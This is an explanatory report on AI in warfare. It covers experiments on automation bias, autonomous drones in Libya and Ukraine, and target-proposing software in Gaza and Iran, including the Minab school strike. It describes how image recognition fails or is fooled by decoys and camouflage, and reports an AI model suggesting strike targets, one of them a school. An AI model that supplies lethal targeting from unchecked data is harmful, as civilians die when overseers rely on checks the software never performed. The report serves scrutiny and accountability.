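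Chance is unlikely to explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. In their model, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted errors once they controlled for who was a cadet. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice.

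The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been tested extensively as when told that it was still being tested. This difference hardly affected how often the young members of the public switched.

The two surveys took place in 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. This is a good answer on skill at the task, but the experiment also measures trust in AI, and public experience of AI changed a great deal in those years. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

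The survey also could not detect errors of omission, because respondents could change an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets were students, the survey took them about 12 minutes, and no lives were at stake. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want the experiment repeated with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

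### Advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulation in which they reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

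When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and 67 percent of the time in the second, which had 423. Their initial answers were right 72 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and 41 percent when the robot disagreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even with a plain machine whose answers appeared in a text box, people changed their minds 65 percent of the time.

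These rates are far higher than those in the aircraft survey, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while Kahn and colleagues counted all wrong advice. Another likely reason is that participants could not check their answers, because the symbol was no longer visible and they received no feedback. They were also only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, on average. Deferring to a competent adviser in that position is reasonable, but participants were wrong to assume without evidence that the robot was competent, especially after it had told them it was fallible. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting and that people with relevant expertise might respond differently.

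*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser in command exercises for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths at the expense of civilians, about half the cadets in each group changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

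The dilemma has no answer that everyone would accept as correct, so this is not automation bias in the usual sense. Every cadet received advice, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds if someone had just asked them again. But the result is a reason to doubt that familiarity makes people resistant to a machine's advice. The order in which an adviser presents its arguments may also matter a good deal.

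### What training and design can fix

Training seems to help if it is specific. When Skitka explained the two errors to participants, they made about a third fewer errors of commission, but still made many. Training could also let operators see the system fail, so that they learn which mistakes it makes and where to look for them.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Both measures reduced overreliance in an earlier study of meal planning. But participants in their own experiments had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Forming a view first is probably not enough when a person has nothing to check it against. Designers can help more by providing independent information, as the direct lines from the satellites did for the officers at SAC in 1980. Explanations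 from the software are a less reliable safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that armed forces should also train judgment more broadly, because no designer can anticipate every fact that bears on a strike. An officer with good judgment might wonder why so many enemy trucks were driving into a besieged town in daylight. The argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it, and good judgment takes time to exercise.

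Suppose software gives an officer a list of 80 targets for an eight-hour shift, and checking each one against separate information takes 20 minutes, so he can check 24. Training may help him choose the 24 most doubtful, and a better screen may cut the time to ten minutes, which would let him check 48. Either way, he must approve the rest unchecked or remove them from the list. If his orders are to clear all 80, he has six minutes for each on average, and he will approve mistakes that he would have caught with more time.

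Such approvals might look like automation bias in the records, but the officer may know full well that the software makes mistakes. His superiors could give him more time, more staff or a shorter list, something no training course or display would do. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in decisions made higher up the organisation and not in the operator's psychology.

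## Weapons that recognise their own targets, 2020 to 2026

An autonomous weapon has no officer to do the checking that those experiments measured. Armed forces had such weapons long before modern AI. The older ones react to a simple signal that few civilians would give off. Some newer ones instead use a camera and learned image recognition, which makes it much harder to foresee what they will attack by mistake.

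### Weapons that match a simple signal

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, is a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a small aircraft that circles over an area until it detects a target. According to a description reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, Harpy can circle for up to nine hours while its receiver scans for the emissions of air-defence radars, and it dives onto any radar it detects. The long flight is useful because crews often switch their radars off to hide them. By contrast, a ship's close-range gun in automatic mode, like the one on the Vincennes, reacts to the speed and course of an incoming object.

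The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls such a description a "target profile", a general approximation of a type of target. Whoever launches the weapon chooses the profile and the area, but not exactly what it will hit or when.

A radar signal makes a good target profile because an air-defence radar has to transmit to find aircraft, and few other things transmit in the same way. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, pointed out that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar. Software that identifies targets by appearance, however, might classify the same child as a soldier. Harpy can still harm civilians, for example if the radar it attacks is next to a clinic.

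### How a program learns what a truck looks like

Nobody can write down a rule for how a military truck looks from every angle, so developers train a program on examples. According to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, they may use thousands of images to teach it categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person". People first label each image with the right category. The program uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn an image's pixels into a score for each category. At first the scores are useless. Training compares them with the label and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the right category's score. After many rounds, the program usually classifies new images correctly if they resemble the ones it trained on.

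Combat footage is therefore valuable. Enabled Intelligence, an American company, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to its library of training data, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

A common last step turns the scores into percentages:

share of one category = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all categories

Suppose a drone's program has only three categories, "military truck", "tank" and "empty road". Its camera records a relief agency's flour truck, and the program gives the categories scores of 4, 1 and 0. To convert these to percentages, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Since e^4 is about 54.6, e^1 about 2.7 and e^0 exactly 1, the sum is 58.3, and "military truck" gets 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94 percent.

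The 94 percent score means that, of the three categories, the image fits "military truck" best. It is not the probability that the truck belongs to the enemy. The shares have to add up to 100 percent even when none of the categories is right. The developers could add a category for civilian trucks, but if the agency bought its trucks from the army, the image cannot show whose they are. They could also set a threshold, so that the drone attacks only above 90 percent, for example. A higher threshold spares some civilians but misses more enemy vehicles, and with a threshold of 90 the drone would still attack a civilian truck that scored 94 as a military one.

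Learned recognition is also brittle. A trained model relies on whatever separated the categories in its training images, which may have little to do with the target. If all the tanks in the training set stood on mud, a tank in snow may score low and a tractor on mud may score high. Kallenborn cited a study in which changing one pixel radically changed a vision system's output. An enemy can't edit single pixels in a drone's camera, though, and Kallenborn said it was an open question how often such errors occur in real use.

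An enemy can change the scene in front of the camera. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. An enemy can also use decoys, since the recognition software may score a plywood missile launcher as high as a real one. Decoys fool people too, but a pilot who wastes a drone on plywood can warn the other pilots the same evening, whereas every drone with the same weights will keep making the same mistake until its developers retrain it.

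### Why tests do not cover the battlefield

To be 95 percent confident that a drone picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, an army would need about 3,000 trials without an error. A drone with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still complete that many without an error about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

That result would hold only for the conditions of the trials. Twelve kinds of vehicle, four seasons, six combinations of light and weather, five viewing angles and five degrees of camouflage make 7,200 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 21.6 million trials. Testers can cut the number drastically by assuming that similar conditions give similar results. Parnas thought that assumption safe for bridges but unsafe for software, and it is not much safer for a trained network. The enemy also has good reason to look for a combination that the testers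 left out.

An accurate test score can still mislead a commander about a new place, because false targets can outnumber real ones where real ones are rare, as they did in missile warning. A drone might recognise 95 percent of military vehicles and mistake 2 percent of civilian ones for military. In an area with 100 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, it would pick out 95 military vehicles and one civilian one. On a road with five military vehicles and 500 civilian ones, it would pick out about five military vehicles and ten civilian ones, so about two-thirds of its targets would be civilian.

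A weapon that keeps learning after approval is even harder to certify. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed data before deployment, from continual learners, which keep updating in the field. Testers can run a static system through known scenarios and find its weaknesses. A continual learner certified in March may behave differently by June, so the certification may no longer apply. An enemy might also use camouflage or deception to influence what the weapon learns. Areej presents this as a future danger and says that the drones reported in Ukraine do not adapt in this way.

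Developers could avoid the problem by freezing the weights, collecting footage from the field, retraining the program at home and testing it again before release. This takes time, during which the enemy's new camouflage keeps working. Weapons that don't learn in the field have a milder version of the same problem. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), observes that armed forces wrote their rules for hardware that changes little during its service life. A software update can greatly expand what a drone does a week after it arrives, and the original approval then means little unless someone repeats the tests.

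### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

In an ordinary drone attack in Ukraine, a pilot watches video from the drone and steers it by radio. Both sides jam the video and control signals, along with satellite navigation. A pilot who loses the picture a few hundred metres from the target will probably miss, so both sides have started using software to control parts of the flight.

The software may take over navigation by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. It may also take over the final approach after the pilot has picked out a vehicle on the screen. Danylo Polozhukho, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told New Scientist that his unit's drones can lock on to a target, track it and steer themselves over the last metres, but that the unit does not use drones that select targets without an operator, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026) reports. According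 to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, machine vision had until then been used on a large scale only for this final approach.

Neither arrangement makes a drone an autonomous weapon. As Outlook India points out, a drone that resists jamming may still need an operator to choose its target.

Jamming is a good argument for these two uses of software but a weaker one for letting it choose targets, which helps only if the link fails before the pilot has found anything to hit. Letting software choose targets also allows a drone to fly with no link at all, so it emits nothing for defenders to detect or jam. Both sides also get round jamming with drones that trail an optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands without radio, although the spool adds weight and limits the range.

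### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A year later a UN panel of experts reported that unmanned aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes close to its target. Its manufacturer says it uses machine learning against targets such as vehicles and people, and an operator can also fly it by hand. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

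Headlines followed, such as Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), though according to the article it was unclear whether the attack had killed anyone. Most readers inferred more than the panel's wording supports. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit whom, and the sentence about data links describes what the drones could do, not whether anyone was flying them that day. The panel mentioned "significant casualties", but in context the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence units, not to the retreating soldiers.

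Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, so it was hard to tell which weapon had caused which death. Both may be right, because the report could suggest that the drones had used machine learning without proving it. Kallenborn also explained that such cases are hard to settle because a Kargu-2 that flies itself looks the same from the ground as one with a pilot.

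### The ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that drones had killed Russian soldiers without human control about two years earlier. By his account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes they switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

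This is stronger than the Libyan evidence in one respect, because someone on the side that launched the drones says outright that they killed people, but it is otherwise weak. According to the Ukrainian channel Inshe TV (2026), Kokhanovskyy was not at the test and did not name the unit that ran it, no recording of the attack exists, and the defence ministry did not answer questions about it. The deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones found afterwards, and in a heavily contested area, artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed the same soldiers. Kokhanovskyy now runs a company that makes automated air defences, so he has a commercial reason to advertise what such software can do.

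Even if the account is true, it doesn't show that the software could tell a soldier from anybody else. Kokhanovskyy said everything in the area would die, which suggests the army relied on choosing a place where only Russian soldiers were likely to be. It is also unclear how well the drones did compared with human pilots, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026), relaying a report by Ars Technica. Anthony King of the University of Exeter thinks human control is still more effective, the Ukrainian site Glavcom (2026) reports. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing a looser rule with the industry.

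### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a cheap fixed-wing Russian drone, a Molniya, came down towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Reports that day gave two dead and nine wounded, according to RBC-Ukraine. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

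The New York Times reported in August that software had chosen the drone's target. It cited Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They said the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The modules had no encryption, so the investigators could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code that listed what the drones should recognise and attack.

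Some of this has outside support. Reporters saw two unexploded drones and photographed the modules, which Nvidia confirmed were its products. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not confirmed any of this.

The missing antennas alone would be weak evidence that the drone chose its own target, because a drone can fly a fixed route to a fixed point without choosing anything, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains. The code is much better evidence, since a drone on a fixed route would not need a list of objects to attack. The investigators say the list included propane tanks, and they believe that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to pick out a tank. Nobody has published a record of this flight. The drone crashed before it reached its target, so the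 point of impact does not show what the software had selected, if it had selected anything yet.

There is therefore good evidence that Russia was testing drones that choose their own final target, and this was probably one of them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. In Rzeczpospolita's account, she said this would be the case if the findings were confirmed. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports that she also cautions that the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

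Many commentators are probably wrong to treat the deaths as a failure of machine judgment about targets, because the drone flew into a building, and an ordinary guided weapon might have done the same. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and more people might have died. The Russian operators who chose the destination are responsible for that, whatever the software did in the last few seconds.

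Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No deaths from those attacks are publicly known.

### Whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

The term "weapon of mass destruction" normally covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have argued that large numbers of armed autonomous drones should count too. With rifles or piloted drones, killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many soldiers, who have to be recruited and paid, and some may refuse. If software chooses the targets, a few people could launch 100 drones or 100,000, and the number of deaths would depend mainly on how many drones they could buy. The parts are also far easier to get than plutonium.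 Nvidia's cheapest Jetson Orin computer costs $249, and the company says it cannot track its products after selling them.

Kokhanovskyy's company is building an air defence battery of 64 interceptor drones that two people are supposed to run, which would cut the staff by 70 to 80 percent, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). At two people per 64 drones, 10,000 drones would need about 310 people. However, an operator must still give the final command for each interception, and the drones target other aircraft.

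Critics of the argument can answer that drones are easier to stop than a nuclear warhead, cost more than they seem to, and often fail. Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of netting against them. If the reported results are complete, at most a few of the ten drones near Bakhmut hit anything. If a drone with its explosive costs $1,000 and one in 20 kills one person, killing 100,000 people would take two million drones, $2 billion and a small army to arm, transport and launch them. A terrorist group could not manage this. A state could, but it would probably have bombs and missiles already.

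The reply depends heavily on that rate of one in 20. Against an undefended city the rate might be one in two, in which case the same number of deaths would take 200,000 drones and $200 million. The difficulty of recognising targets reliably also protects civilians less than it seems to, because an attacker who wants to kill whoever is there doesn't need software that can tell soldiers from farmers. Help Net Security's opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* accepts the military use of such weapons but describes deliberate use by governments against civilians as the gravest danger. Autonomous drones are not weapons of mass destruction at present, but cheaper drones and better navigation would bring them closer to being so even if recognition never improved.

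Mako worries about swarms for a different reason. If one side fields drones that attack without approval, the other may have to automate its defences, and the two sets of software could escalate a clash before any officer understood what was happening. He compares this to a flash crash, in which trading programs send a stock market down within minutes. Inadvertent escalation of this kind is so far only a hypothesis.

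### Precision and soldiers' lives

Arguments for these weapons compare them with the alternatives. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu compares the Kargu-2 with long-range artillery. A shell kills whoever is near where it lands, while the drone sets off a small charge next to one target. Nasu asks why the drone would be less humane than a barrage if its software can reliably pick out soldiers. Christof Heyns's 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, which Rešlová also reprints, describes a related argument, in which supporters compare the machines with the people who would otherwise decide, and say that people at war often decide badly. On this view, if machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might even be a duty to use them.

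Autonomy can also save the lives of the soldiers who use it. Piloted drones already keep infantry out of some attacks, but the pilots have to work within reach of the enemy, and radio signals can reveal the pilots' position. A drone that needs no signals lets them leave after launching it.

All of this depends on the software being reliable, and the ability to hit a chosen point is no evidence that it is. A drone can strike within centimetres of where its software aimed and still hit a flour truck that the software mistook for a military vehicle. Nasu proposes limiting where commanders may use such weapons. The drone that mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones would not make that error in an area with no civilians. This is sensible, and it is roughly how Kokhanovskyy describes the test near Bakhmut. It requires commanders to know that the area is empty of civilians and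 will stay empty until the last drone has come down.

Even there, the law forbids attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Nasu acknowledges that image recognition may fail to identify them. A program could perhaps learn that a man who drops his rifle is surrendering, but an unconscious man may still be holding his. The problem would have been acute in Libya, where the reported targets were soldiers in retreat.

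The benefit is therefore largest when an autonomous drone replaces artillery in an empty area, and smallest when it replaces a drone whose pilot can see soldiers raising their hands to surrender. Ukraine's newer interceptors keep much of the benefit and still leave the choice of target to the pilot, who selects the incoming drone and orders the attack while the software does the flying. An army that used this method against ground targets would lose only the attacks in which jamming cut the link before the pilot had chosen a target.

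## Software that proposes targets: Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026

The pilot of a Ukrainian interceptor picks one target at a time, but software helped draw up lists of hundreds or thousands of targets for Israeli officers in Gaza in 2023 and American officers preparing to attack Iran in 2026. People approved the attacks in both Gaza and Iran, but most of what outsiders know about how carefully they checked the targets comes from anonymous insiders.

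### How software draws up a target list

Targeting software starts from information that an armed force already has, such as phone data, satellite images and records of enemy buildings. Israel's Lavender scores people by how many characteristics they share with militants and proposes those with high scores as targets. The American Maven Smart System combines records so that staff can quickly see which possible targets suit the aims of an operation. In both cases, an officer is supposed to check the proposal against other information before anyone plans a strike.

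The two methods fail in different ways. A scoring program can score a shopkeeper as a likely militant, while a program that gathers records can work as designed and still propose a school as a target if the record it copies lists the building as a barracks.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

A book published in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. argued for software that proposes targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The general wanted a machine that could produce thousands of potential targets during a war. He argued that people were a "human bottleneck", too slow both at finding targets and at approving them.

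Israel had at least two programs that proposed targets in the war that began in October 2023. The Gospel proposes buildings and Lavender proposes people, according to Mezha.Media. The published claims about Lavender come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham. By their account, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The data behind it included some Palestinian civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024), so the program may have learned to treat some features of a rescue worker's life as signs of a militant.

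The officers said the army knew that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, presumably counting only the people it marked as militants. A 10 percent error rate across Gaza's roughly two million people would mean some 200,000 mistakes, far more than a list of 37,000 could account for. If one name in ten on the full list was wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

Many of the mistakes arose because Lavender identified suspects by their phones. Common Dreams relays one officer's account that if a suspect had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, the army would bomb that person at home with his family. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", followed targets until they entered their family homes, according to The Conversation.

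Officers were supposed to catch such mistakes. One told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male, and that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp". This check would miss the mistake if a suspect had given his phone to his son.

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so one officer could finish the list in 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 50 officers. A more careful check therefore mostly required more staff, though 20 minutes may still be too short to establish who is carrying a phone. According to another article in The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye in 2023 that it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every target the software proposed. That may well have been true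 with the staff available, but the army also decided how long the list would be and how fast to work through it.

Israel's military disputes this account. It says its software only advises and people make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require an independent examination and still give its officers 20 seconds to do it. The denial would be more convincing if the military published how long its reviewers took and how many names they rejected.

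### The limits that commanders set

With a scoring program, somebody has to choose the score above which a person counts as a target, and that choice determines how many people go on the list. Suppose a cutoff of 90 gives an army 10,000 names, of which 500 are wrong. Its commanders want more targets, so they lower the cutoff to 70 and get 37,000 names, of which 3,700 are wrong. The program is the same, but 3,200 of the 27,000 extra names are wrong, or about 12 percent, compared with 5 percent of the shorter list.

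+972's sources said that the army loosened its criteria, and that most people on the list were so unimportant that officers spent only a few seconds on each.

Commanders also decide how many bystanders they are willing to kill along with a target. Intelligence sources said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and used unguided bombs that destroyed whole houses, according to Sumability's *Israel's AI-powered targeting system under scrutiny over civilian deaths in Gaza*, a short digest of press coverage.

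If those claims are right, the limit on bystanders probably mattered more than the software's error rate. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the person on the list and five bystanders, well below the reported limit, and the program is right 90 percent of the time. The strikes kill 90 militants and 510 civilians, of whom ten were marked by mistake and 500 were bystanders. A perfect program would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 of those civilians. Keeping the flawed program but limiting bystander deaths to one per strike would save 400.

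So an army could fix every fault in such a program and still kill most of the same civilians. But the software probably contributed to the deaths too, because without it the army would probably not have had 37,000 names to apply its limits to.

### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned its part with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and lets commanders follow an operation from targeting to command and control, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

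In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg. A commander can use the time saved to manage with fewer staff, check each target more thoroughly or strike more targets. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

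Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It is unclear how many of these were already in the military's databases. The site in Minab, at least, had been in one for years.

The pace on the first day works out as follows:

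24 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

1,000 targets × 1% wrong = 10 wrong targets

The 86 seconds are the average time between targets hit and do not measure how long staff had to check each one. Staff had begun the list before the war and worked on many targets at once. If 50 teams had shared 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each team would have had 72 minutes per target. Reducing the number of mistakes is harder, because even a process that was right 99.9 percent of the time would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one wrong target in 1,000, if the errors were independent. The Wall Street Journal, which The Decoder cites, put the total number of targets for the first few days at over 3,000.

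Planners had a military reason to hurry, but it applied only to targets that posed a threat or might move. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, and missiles that survived the first day could have killed American soldiers.

### How a school stayed on the target list

One of the first day's targets was in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran, where the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard had a base. In satellite images from 2013, the building that later became the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school was inside the same compound as the base. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

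Workers seem to have finished the separation by 2017. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, they had also taken down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had had an online presence for years. In December 2025, two months before the strike, a satellite recorded dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the yard.

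An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged a note about them in a tool that had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB and MARS, still listed the school as part of the military base in February 2026.

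CNN reported in July 2026 that the target-development platform contained warnings that some of the information on Iran was years out of date and needed checking. A senior officer had to approve any flagged target before it could go on the strike list, according to Antena 3's Romanian retelling of the report, *CNN*. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of the three said the reason was "expediency".

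Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war and not enough time. They began with mobile targets and those that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and had largely finished these when the bombing started. Fixed sites came later, and many of their records were more than ten years old, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

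It made sense to strike the missile launchers first, because they may have been moved by the next day. Buildings stay where they are, so commanders could have taken the unchecked ones off the first day's list and struck them later. Waiting would have lost some surprise, since officers might have left a naval headquarters once the war began, but the loss would probably have been small for a building that nobody had checked in ten years.

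The entry then went into Maven with the other potential targets, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts confirmed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that staff often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir had employees at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so the misunderstanding should have been easy to clear up.

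Some of Centcom's staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that it did not perform. Skitka's students made the same kind of error when their aid failed to report an event, but they had good reason to expect a report.

The Bloomberg investigation describes staff who waited for software to warn them, and it is unclear how this fits with CNN's account of commanders who received a warning and set it aside. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and most of the staff were working in another. An analyst who saw no warning in Maven might then have assumed that the record was sound, not knowing that a senior officer had already waived the alert.

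The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not look at the site either. Such teams map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Around 200 people once worked on it, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by about 90 percent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Reviews by these teams had become routine but were not mandatory, and planners decided not to involve the group. Officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A specialist would probably have noticed the playground by checking a recent satellite image, but not by relying on the database.

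Military lawyers had the same difficulty. Just Security notes that a legal review based on the old classification could not have exposed the mistake, because the target was listed as a naval base. Checks that all depend on one source add little to a single check, as in June 1980, when one circuit fed false numbers to several command posts. American doctrine requires staff to confirm a target's current status, and an optional procedure called target vetting tests the intelligence behind it. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether the review included target vetting.

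### The strike and the dead

The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 on a Saturday morning, while the children were in class. The Bloomberg investigation reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Just Security describes three impacts. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them, and the second impact hit that room. Nobody has established whether American officers knew the result of the first impact before the next missile struck, or whether they could still have stopped that missile.

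Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, of whom 168 were children and 14 were teachers. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives the same figures, listing 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and says the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

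### What the inquiries have found

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, the officials told Bloomberg. President Trump first blamed Iran, then expressed doubt about who was to blame, and finally promised to accept whatever the Pentagon found, KTNV reported. The military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, linked the impact to an American attack.

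The full report has been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections in November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. On 27 November 2026, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

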